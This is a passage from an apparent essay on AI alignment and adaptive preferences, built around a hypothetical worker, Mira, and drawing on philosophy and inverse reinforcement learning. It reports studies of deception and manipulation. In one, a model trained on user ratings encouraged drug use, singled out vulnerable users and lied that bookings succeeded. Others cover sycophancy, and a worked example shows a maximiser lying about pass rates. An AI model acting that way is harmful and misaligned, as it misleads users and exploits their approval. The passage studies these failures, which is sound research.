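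This is good evidence that the numbers leave out something important, plausibly the way the preference forms. The trainer can tell Diana exactly what it is doing, and the nudge still works. Bob might lose interest if he learned that the system had picked his videos because believers give higher ratings. Colburn's test would then tell apart two cases that the payoffs do not. In principle, a designer could add such facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could record everything morally relevant about a realistic case.

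### Legitimate change and limits on influence

Nora Ammann's essays on *The Value Change Problem* (2023) start from the premise that people's values can change, and that only some of these changes are legitimate. Since AI systems can affect how values change, she sees two opposite dangers. A system may cause illegitimate change, as when its prediction that people want something helps make them want it. Or it may prevent legitimate change by holding people to a simplified version of the values they had when it learned them.

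Ammann judges whether a preference change is legitimate by the process behind it, and especially by whether the person can take part in the change and correct its course. If Mira sat in on a class, asked questions and could stop at any time, she might come to want the qualification legitimately, although she couldn't have predicted what she would value about it. If an assistant instead kept showing her success stories selected to wear down her resistance, she could form the same preference illegitimately. The account fits these cases well, but control is a matter of degree, and Ammann doesn't say how much is enough.

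Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose something closer to an engineering specification in *Constructive Alignment*. They think that Carroll and colleagues' cautious definition would usually recommend doing nothing, and that influence is neither avoidable nor always bad. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

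- It should not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should not regret the result when she looks back from the end of the period.
- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For the third limit, they compare the person's expected preferences at time t with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the difference, δ the largest difference allowed at any time and B the total budget, the system must satisfy

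Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose that without the assistant, Mira's value for the course would stay at −2.2. Talking to former students raises it by 1 unit a month for three months, to +0.8. The monthly differences are 1, 2 and 3, which use up 6 units of budget. If her employer's assistant instead lowers it at the same pace, to −5.2, that also uses 6 units. Any limit on the amount of influence would therefore allow both changes or neither, even though one helps her and the other harms her.

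The other limits partly serve that purpose. The fourth would stop the employer's assistant if it relied on false claims. The second helps less than it seems to, because if Mira had come to despise courses, she might look back without regret.

Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention, though suited to limiting manipulation, is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. If scarcity has taught Mira to want little, not intervening lets scarcity keep shaping her preferences. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as the influence of a human tutor in an educational system, but whoever picks the tutor then decides what good influence looks like. The proposal also leaves its thresholds and measures open, and they have not tested it on real people.

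### What users reward

There is experimental evidence that systems trained on approval learn to manipulate the people who give it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use in therapy-style chats with users who wanted to hear that, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2 percent of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the rest.

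The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that the training process can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does. Language models played all the users, and the background notes on the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or dependent, which made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people would be.

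A milder version of the problem soon reached real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51 percent of these cases, on average, the models said the poster was not at fault.

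Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined it was their own. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right than people who got non-sycophantic ones, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about 1.5 points in the first experiment and 0.5 points in the second. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

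These results show that the AI's answers influenced what people intended to do, not only what they believed. They don't show whether anyone failed to apologise or whether the effect lasted. Both groups got an answer from an AI, so some of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical. For a company that trains on approval, the ratings are the most worrying result, because the answer that made people less willing to repair a relationship got higher ratings.

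Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They had another copy of Claude classify the conversations so that no person had to read them. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of the user forming a distorted picture of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed the user's belief that they were being persecuted. Severe risks to users' value judgements, or to whether their actions reflected their values, were rarer. Milder risks were much more common in some areas, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 percent of conversations carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

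Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having taken on false beliefs, but it was far lower when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or made judgements at odds with them. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it straight away, with comments like "it wasn't me".

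People objected to an influence when they noticed it and approved of it when they did not, which looks like Elster's distinction in real data. But part of this split comes from the method, because Sharma and colleagues often identified distorted actions by the user's own expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs up. The people who rate conversations are also not typical users. The ratings do show that approval is poor evidence that an influence was harmless.

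Training on something better than raw approval may reduce the problem without removing it. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement. They then selected among Claude's replies using a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting replies this way did not make the harmful ones much more or much less common.

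An assistant might learn from Mira's ratings that she prefers to hear that courses are overrated. If it agreed with her often enough, it would partly cause her refusals, and it would then treat them as confirmation that it had learned her preferences correctly.

### Causes that nobody chose

Every preference is shaped partly by things the person did not choose, such as genes, parents and first language. If that were enough to discredit a preference, a system would have no preferences left to align with.

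This objection defeats only a crude version of the view. Colburn objects to influences that have to stay hidden, and Christman to histories that the person would repudiate. Neither requires people to have chosen what shaped their preferences. A subtler version of the objection survives, because Christman's test depends on how Mira reacts to her history, and her reaction also has unchosen causes. Checking the history of that reaction would start the same kind of regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account. Christman stops the regress by requiring a capacity to reflect rather than a reaction free of unchosen causes. This seems reasonable, because we can still identify some influences that corrupt her reflection even if we can't check them all.

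Evolution makes the objection harder to dismiss. Natural selection favoured creatures that put their relatives first and distrusted outsiders, and it would have done so whether or not those values were correct. Philosophers who make *evolutionary debunking arguments* infer that having such values is poor evidence that they are correct. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad apply these arguments to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024). They argue that debunking arguments complicate the choice of which values to align a system with, limit what could count as a good solution, and make a solution harder to implement. A system that learned people's values perfectly might learn values that shouldn't guide it. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which rival views about values share influence over the system. A debunking argument could then reduce a value's influence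 without eliminating it.

Colburn's and Christman's tests work fairly well for evolved preferences. A mother can learn why selection favoured parents who love their children and still love hers just as much, while someone who learns the likely origin of his distrust of foreigners may want to be rid of it. Debunking arguments depend instead on whether the process that produced a value was sensitive to whether the value was correct, which matters only if the value can be correct or incorrect. If Mira enjoys evenings with friends because her ancestors needed company to survive, the enjoyment is still hers, and it involves no claim that could be incorrect.

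Lowered hopes are different, because they usually contain judgements as well as tastes. If Mira thinks that courses are for other people, or that someone in her position shouldn't push herself forward, she could be mistaken. After a life with few opportunities, she would have come to believe this whether or not it was true, so her belief is weak evidence about what she could do or deserves. This seems the most defensible reason to care about how a preference formed. It extends the correction of factual errors from things the assistant could look up, such as the price of the course, to judgements that nobody can look up.

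Judging preferences by how they were formed also doesn't identify another preference to follow. Discrediting the fox's opinion of the grapes doesn't show that they are sweet. Similarly, Mira's history may give the assistant a reason to discount her distaste for the course, which the Boltzmann model estimated at −2.2 units, but it doesn't show that she likes the course.

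## The view that preferences should be judged against well-being, rights or social roles

Even if the assistant has good reason to distrust Mira's distaste for the course, it still needs a way to decide whether the course would be good for her. The last of the five views is that it should look at what her preference is for. On this view, a wish to put up with hunger or beatings deserves less weight than a wish for food and safety, however well informed and reflective the person is, because hunger and beatings harm people. The standard might be a theory of well-being, a set of rights, or the duties of a role such as nursing. It can't simply be another set of preferences, since those could have the same faults as the ones it is meant to check.

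### Wanting less and reporting less

The economist Amartya Sen argued that the wants of people reconciled to deprivation are a poor measure of how they are doing. Suppose a woman has four of the ten things she wants, and over the years she stops wanting five of the other six. She now has only one unmet want, although she has the same four things. A government that sent help to the people with the most unmet wants would pass her over in favour of someone equally poor who still wanted all ten. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, draws on Sen's work about women whose preferences have adjusted to second-class status. She concludes that policy aimed at satisfying preferences is biased towards leaving things as they are.

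Reports of illness raise a similar problem. People in the Indian state of Kerala live longer and have more schooling than people in most of the country, yet they report the most illness. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* puts reported illness in 2018 at 294 per 1,000 people in Kerala and 79 per 1,000 nationally. Sen has cited Kerala's high rates as a sign that people with education and access to doctors notice illnesses that others accept as normal. But Kerala's population is also older, and good hospitals keep sick people alive, so part of the gap probably reflects more actual illness. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, tested the idea more directly by comparing older Indians' ratings of their own health with objective signs of disability and illness. They found that the region where a woman lived generally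 affected how she perceived her health. People who give the same report can therefore differ in health, though this doesn't mean that the most deprived people always report the least illness. Lucas's study of people who became disabled suggests that many people do report hardship.

Sen proposed looking at people's *capabilities*, which are what they are actually able to do and be, rather than their income, because people need different amounts of money to do the same things. A wheelchair user needs more than other people to get around, and where custom discourages women from studying, it usually costs more to teach a woman to read than a man. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) contrasts capabilities with *functionings*, the things a person achieves, such as being well fed. Someone who is fasting goes without food, just as someone who is starving does, but is able to eat.

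For Mira, this means asking whether she could take the course if she chose to. A free place isn't enough if the last bus leaves before the class ends, or if her employer sacks people who ask for evenings off. Her assistant could look into both without deciding whether she ought to want the course. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends Sen's argument to preferences that AI systems produce. An assistant could do everything Mira asked while gradually making her less able to change her mind about what to ask for, and the loss would not show in how satisfied she was.

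### A list of central capabilities

Nussbaum (2011) points out in *Creating Capabilities* that Sen sets neither a specific list of capabilities nor a minimum level of them. In 2003 she had argued that this leaves his view too vague to determine what justice requires. Someone has to say which freedoms matter, because some are trivial or harmful and some limit others. For example, an employer's freedom to sack whomever he likes limits his workers' freedom to study.

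Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and lists ten capabilities that such a life needs: life itself, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nussbaum argues that a society, however rich, is not fully just unless it secures all ten for every citizen, up to some threshold. Each society can work out the details, and Nussbaum regards the list as open to revision.

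Such a list lets one criticise a preference for its content. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes a woman whose husband abused her, and who did not yet think that he was violating her rights. Nussbaum holds that a preference to put up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect one's body. She would still object if the woman were right that the law gave wives no protection, so her objection does not depend on the woman having a false belief about the law.

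Nussbaum's list also includes education and the chance to seek work on equal terms with others, so it gives grounds for complaint if Mira's town offers no courses. It gives much weaker grounds for overriding her refusal once a course is open to her, since she could have all ten capabilities and still decline. Nussbaum stresses that pushing people into activities one considers valuable is very different from leaving the choice to them.

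### Khader's test

Serene Khader wanted a way to identify harmful preferences without treating the people who have them as damaged. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is mainly about development work with poor women in the global South. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
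- The person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
- She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require adaptive preferences to form unconsciously. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because that would suggest that people are merely victims of their circumstances. She thinks many of them are making reasonable choices among poor options. One of her examples is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband although he may infect her with HIV. Calling this woman irrational would be a mistake, because she cares about her health but could lose her income and physical safety if she angered him.

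Khader also denies that such people lack autonomy. She rejects several tests based on how a person forms or endorses her preferences, finding each implausible, unsuited to development work or morally objectionable. She also objects to theories that call a person autonomous only if she holds certain values, because they would encourage people to abandon their whole system of values. She thinks people usually still want what is good for them in some parts of life. A woman who always eats last might still hide money for her daughter's schooling, and an outsider could support that effort instead of trying to change everything she believes.

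The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that even if it is wrong or useless to tell people to abandon parts of their culture, it doesn't follow that their preferences are autonomous. This reply is logically sound, but it matters less to someone deciding how to help, who can avoid calling a woman non-autonomous without settling whether she is.

Khader calls her procedure *deliberative perfectionism*. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others whether or not people want them. Outsiders start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, then work out with the people concerned what it requires and what to change. They must not mistake making the best of a bad situation for a preference, overlook trade-offs that the situation forces on people, or treat a good life as deprived because it is unfamiliar. Any of these mistakes could lead an assistant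 to misread Mira. She may have nobody to look after her mother in the evenings, be afraid of losing her job, or care more about her family than about a career. In the first case, a daytime class would help but encouragement would not. When a choice is rational in the circumstances, Khader recommends changing the circumstances rather than the preference.

Mira's refusal probably doesn't meet the first condition either. If she has enough to live on, is safe and has good company, turning down better pay is consistent with basic flourishing, and her preference isn't adaptive in Khader's sense, however low her hopes are. Her refusal would meet the condition only if her present work were so dangerous or badly paid that she couldn't live decently. A standard of basic flourishing therefore gives an assistant far fewer reasons to interfere than a standard of the best life she could have.

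Some people may still not want to flourish after a respectful discussion, and Khader admits that these are difficult cases for her theory.

### Adding a condition of autonomy

Some philosophers doubt that Khader's account of adaptive preferences can avoid relying on autonomy. By her third condition, a preference isn't adaptive if the person would keep it in better circumstances, even if it harms them. But if flourishing is the standard, it is unclear why this should make a difference. A natural explanation is that a preference someone would keep even with good alternatives is truly their own, which is a claim about autonomy.

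A mixed account allows outsiders to question a preference only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person also lacked enough autonomy in forming it. One version counts a person as autonomous enough only if she recognised alternatives that were really valuable. The other requires only that she had alternatives she thought worth serious consideration. Suppose a depressed man prefers not to seek help, after seriously considering other options that were no better. The first version still lets outsiders question his preference, while the second does not. The first therefore applies to more harmful preferences, but the second shows more respect for people's own judgement, which is also an aim of Rosa Terlazzo's purely autonomy-based account.

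The second version seems better suited to an assistant, which knows little about what is valuable in Mira's life but can ask her what she has considered. If she thought seriously about the course and turned it down, the assistant should accept her refusal. If she gave up hope long ago and has not seen any course as a real possibility since, the assistant would have reason to question her refusal, but only if declining also kept her from a decent life.

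### Interests and fair principles

Gabriel applies these ideas to AI. He thinks people disagree less about the core parts of human well-being, such as health, security, education, relationships and self-worth, than about which ends are rational. An AI system that served these interests would not help its user harm herself, and it would be less likely to harm others. He therefore suggests, as a rough limit on acceptable AI, that it should not act against human interests. But serving someone's interests is not enough, because stealing may be in a person's interest. An assistant that served only Mira's interests might forge her entry qualifications. Gabriel prefers moral principles that let people direct a system within limits, such as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

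He says designers need a fair way to choose principles. He does not ask them to discover the true moral theory, because even if they found it, they couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument. He considers three ways of choosing.

One approach is to start from human rights, which people in many traditions accept for different reasons. Rights against being harmed have the widest support, but they don't settle what an assistant should do about an evening class. A right to education would offer more guidance, but such positive rights have less support.

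Another is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel expects them to want safety, probably some human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. Someone who could turn out to be either Mira or a contented person who hates being pestered would probably want assistants to mention free courses and to stop when asked.

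The third is to combine people's actual views, by adding them up or through voting and public discussion. Adding them up is difficult because a person's preferences can be inconsistent, and because social choice theorists have proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a certain few mild conditions all at once.

### The standards of a role

Tan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to build a system that does whatever it morally ought to do. They propose a narrower target, which is to meet the standards that fit the system's social role. Part of their argument is that when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so a system that simply follows preferences has no basis for choosing between them.

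They argue that training on human feedback already resembles their proposal more than the usual description of such training suggests. A rater who picks the more helpful of two answers is judging how well each meets a standard, rather than saying what she wants for herself. Even someone who hates evening classes can recognise a clear, accurate explanation of how to enrol in one. On this account, the system learns from her choices what counts as helpful.

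For a general-purpose system, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating them. It respects other people too, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

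This gives a plausible reason why two systems could treat the same refusal differently. A careers adviser should ask why Mira turned down a useful course, but a program that only sorts her mail should not. Li (2026) makes a related point about hospitals in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Nurses may focus more on care of the whole person and doctors more on accurate diagnosis, although both professions accept principles such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm. A designer who pooled their preferences would lose that difference in focus.

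But the accepted standards of a role can be as unjust as anyone's preferences. A company could decide that its staff assistant's job is to stop people leaving, and hiding offers of training would then count as good work. Tan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards, which would give both Mira and her employer a say.

### A floor beneath preferences

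In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject this answer because people with bad values might negotiate a bad standard. They propose that AI systems aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Once a system meets these requirements, it should adapt to people's language and customs, and to reasonable disagreements such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The requirements exclude a preference only if a system could not serve it without being incompetent, inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful, so they do not test whether the preference is good for the person.

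Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which 54 percent of people in Lebanon and 25 percent in Jordan had used personal connections to get public services. They call this a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and argue that an AI system that helped people do it would strengthen the institutions that make it necessary. That may be right, but Khader would warn against inferring what people want from what they do, since many of these people might prefer an office that served them without personal connections.

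Another of Kazeev and Phan's figures does concern beliefs. About 30 percent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Hitting a child at home is also lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, they note, where their floor would rule out the practice only on the basis of facts about how it affects children. Those facts may be enough here, but the case suggests that the floor rules out less than their examples of bad values imply.

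In Mira's case, the floor requires the assistant to tell her the truth about the fee and not to exaggerate her chance of passing. It does very little about resignation that isn't based on a factual error. Kazeev and Phan say that one could judge educational advice by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They say the choice depends on the user's goal or, where people dispute the goal, is open to reasonable disagreement.

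### Building a standard into a system

A designer can add well-being to what the system maximises. If U(a) is how much Mira prefers the result of action a, W(a) is the designer's estimate of how good it is for her, and λ is the weight given to that estimate, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ · W(a)

Declining scores 0 on both measures. She values the course at −2.2, and suppose the designer estimates that it would improve her life by 4. The system then favours the course whenever λ is above 0.55. Nothing Mira has ever chosen tells the designer what λ should be. A single total for well-being also lets a gain in one area make up for a loss in another, whereas Nussbaum requires each capability to reach its own threshold. If cᵢ is the level of capability i and mᵢ its minimum, her requirement is a set of constraints:

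cᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i

The difference matters most for honesty. Suppose the course would improve Mira's life by 5 units, and she would enrol with a probability of 0.4 if the assistant told her the true pass rate, or 0.7 if it exaggerated. The expected gains are 2 and 3.5, so a system that maximises well-being minus a penalty for lying will lie whenever the penalty is below 1.5. If the course were worth 50 units, the penalty would have to be at least 15 to deter the lie. Kazeev and Phan predict this sort of deception for any system judged only by outcomes, since false confidence in a treatment can help patients keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. The assistant could still choose which true things to emphasise and when to mention them.

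Constraints are hard to write and to enforce. Gabriel notes that the most promising method requires designers to specify them fully in advance, and that systems tend to satisfy them only approximately. A rule against ever hiding a chance to study would make Mira's assistant forward every advertisement for a worthless diploma. Constraints can also conflict, leaving the system no permitted action except to refuse. Kazeev and Phan accept refusal as a fallback, but if the assistant says nothing about the pass rate because it isn't certain, Mira has only her own pessimistic guess to rely on.

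Written principles are more flexible. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. One principle might be: "Tell people about free chances to learn, but accept an informed refusal." A model could apply this sensibly to both the worthless diploma and the real course. It might also give too much weight to one half of the principle and either nag Mira or give up after her first no. In 2024, Tan and colleagues warned that even strong language models had trouble matching human judgement on subtle moral questions, and doubted that self-criticism would make a model's reasoning reliable.

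Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want developers to aim for human flourishing as well as safety, and they consider constitutions one useful method. They also warn against treating well-being as a quantity to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. They would therefore let each user choose between an assistant that only follows instructions and one that supports her longer-term aims. This suits Mira if she is procrastinating, since she could choose the second kind. If she expects little from life, however, she may not bother to change the settings, and the company's default will determine how much her assistant does for her.

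### Who sets the standard

Nussbaum answers the worry about who writes the list by keeping it general, open to revision and subject to each society's own interpretation. That helps only if people like Mira can take part in revising it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports the philosopher Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. Such inequality also exists in AI. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on ethical principles for AI, which found that companies and private industry had produced the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. One obvious remedy is to ask more people. Li describes a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules, but warns that taking part requires time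 and organisation, so the method could favour groups that already have both.

A related objection is that any universal standard imposes one culture's values on others. Nussbaum replies that people in every culture ask what they are able to do and be. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and fills in the details with the people concerned. These replies work well for hunger and violence, which people in most cultures regard as bad. They work less well for Mira, because an idea of flourishing vague enough for everyone to accept may not settle whether a qualification is worth her evenings. Kazeev and Phan argue that their floor is different because each part has an external test, such as checking a claim against the facts. Such a test can measure accuracy without asking what people prefer, but it doesn't show that accuracy should outrank, say, loyalty to one's family. Kazeev and Phan concede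 that relying on external tests is itself a choice made within a tradition.

People's agreement about a standard may also be adapted to the options they have had. If nobody in Mira's district has ever had the chance to take a course, they might all agree that a good assistant doesn't bother people about courses. Gabriel would reply that principles need lasting support, so people must still endorse them after seeing them in practice. That test works if the first version of the principles is generous, but under a stingy version people may never have the experiences that would lead them to ask for more, and may therefore keep endorsing it.

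Nussbaum avoids this problem by making entitlements partly independent of what people prefer, but her list still needs a justification. If it rests on people's considered agreement, that agreement could also be adapted to their circumstances. People who understand dignity differently have little reason to accept a list based on the idea of dignity alone. It is probably most reasonable to treat agreement as evidence about what is good for people, and to give more weight to those who have lived under more than one arrangement. In Mira's district, that would mean listening to people who finished or dropped out of a course, as well as those who have never been offered a place.

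## Whether choices can show which preferences are mistaken or adapted

On all five views, what the assistant should do about Mira's refusals depends on why she refuses. People who want to correct false beliefs need to know whether she has one, and people who distrust preferences formed in hardship need to know whether hardship formed hers. Choices are the assistant's most plentiful evidence, but there is a proof that choices alone, however many, cannot show why she refuses.

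### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. Some of these functions, such as a constant one, explain nothing because they fit any behaviour. If every outcome is worth the same to Mira, whatever she does is optimal. Martin adds in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward function by five does not change the behaviour it explains.

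Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying all of Mira's utilities by five leaves her preferring the same things. If she always does what is best for her, observing her in more situations can remove much of the rest, because an observer can discard any reward function that fails to fit even one of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes.

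### Armstrong and Mindermann's proof

They describe a person by a reward function R and a choice model p, which takes R as its input and gives her behaviour as its output. Her behaviour, π, is a complete rule for what she would do in every possible situation. A pair explains it if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming it already knows π exactly. Watching her can teach it nothing more, so it only has to work out which p and R produced π.

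Their first theorem is that for any R, some p makes the equation true. The one-line proof is to let p be the choice model that ignores its input and always outputs π. Mira's refusals are then compatible with her longing for the course, hating it, or wanting something unrelated to it.

The obvious reply is that this choice model is silly and that a sensible observer would look for the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both p and R, and argued that it doesn't help. Any pair that explains Mira's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, because a program can just apply p to R. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a few extra lines of code turn π into each of three absurd explanations, which are therefore about as simple as an explanation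 can be:

| How Mira chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She follows π, whatever she wants | Nothing, because every outcome is worth 0 |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To follow π, which is worth 1, while anything else is worth 0 |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid following π, which is worth −1, while anything else is worth 0 |

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include such oddities and take sides where people disagree about what is rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

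Another absurd explanation needs no conjecture. Take the correct p and R, whatever they are. Replace R with −R, so that everything Mira wants becomes something she wants to avoid. Then replace p with −p, a choice model that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This mirror image is as simple as the truth, give or take two minus signs.

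In the Boltzmann model, a negative β produces the mirror image, because it means that Mira tends to choose whatever is worse for her. If V is the value of the course to her compared with declining, then

P(decline) / P(accept) = exp(−β · V)

With β = 1 and V = −2.2, the right side is exp(2.2), or about 9. It is the same with β = −1 and V = +2.2. Both versions predict nine refusals in ten, so observing more refusals can't distinguish them, and as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, either works for making predictions. But if the assistant decides for Mira, it should turn the course down in the first case and enrol her in the second.

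Hedging doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that a system with no information about the true R risks at least half of the greatest possible loss, however it acts. For Mira, the greatest loss is 2.2 units. An assistant that chose by tossing a coin would lose 1.1 units on average whichever version was true, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

The argument about simplicity has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that represents the correct explanation by the single symbol 0, but they would have to know the correct explanation first. Penalising slow programs doesn't work either, because a program for the explanation that Mira follows π whatever she wants runs about as fast as one for π. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that no conclusion about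 what ought to be follows from facts about what is. They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

### What one assumption can do

A modest assumption rules out the mirror image. Suppose the course came with a cash payment that everyone agrees would be worth 3 units to Mira.

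| Explanation | Value of the course with the cash | Share of offers she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, and the course alone is worth −2.2 | +0.8 | 69% |
| β = −1, and the course alone is worth +2.2 | +5.2 | About 0.5% |
| β = −1, the course alone is worth +2.2, and the cash is worth −3 | −0.8 | 69% |

If Mira starts accepting about two offers in three, the observer can rule out the negative β unless she also dislikes money. The proof shows that some such explanation will always fit, but defending it requires claiming that she dislikes everything she seems to want, including food, company and freedom from pain, which hardly anyone would accept.

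Assuming that Mira likes money helps much less in choosing between the explanations that people actually dispute. She could like money and be either procrastinating or content as she is. To decide between these, someone has to judge whether her plan last week or her reluctance today counts as what she wants. The theorem therefore matters most in ordinary cases, where each explanation is sensible and people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

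A modest assumption, that people are close to rational, also made most of the difference in the simulations by Shah and colleagues.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Even a designer with sensible assumptions won't describe people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a system assuming perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, while one using the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed, for example, that a system using the Boltzmann model with the wrong β can still rank the options correctly. This is why the system would infer from Mira's refusals that she prefers declining the course to taking it, whatever positive β it assumes.

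Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how large the errors can get. Their measure of distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when both functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. They counted a choice model as robust to a given mistake if the mistake can never move the inferred reward function more than a set distance from the true one. The usual models are robust to a wrong β, but not to a wrong discount rate or wrong assumptions about the effects of people's actions. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

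A small error about patience has this effect because it compounds over time. Suppose the work of the course has a value of −3 units to Mira now, the benefit arrives in 24 months, and the total value inferred from her refusals is −2.2. The benefit must then be worth 0.8 units to her today. If she discounts the future by 5 percent a month, it will be worth 2.7 units when it arrives, which is too little to outweigh the work. If she discounts by 10 percent a month, it will be worth 10 units. An assistant that gave later benefits full weight would advise against the course in the first case and urge her to enrol in the second.

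Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found reasons for both worry and hope. They considered tasks where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, they could construct an imaginary person who behaved almost exactly as the choice model predicted, but whose wants the system would misjudge by a large margin. The construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the system happened to see. Under a smoothness condition, they proved a much more encouraging result:

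expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and c is larger the more strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.1 and D is 0.01, the limit is 0.2, and halving D halves the limit. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition. But in their tests with simulated biases and real people's play in a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

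Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Values of −0.1 and +0.1 for Mira's course are close but lead to opposite decisions, while −2 and −20 are far apart but lead to the same one. They also object to the result's assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption and say they wanted to study errors in the model separately.

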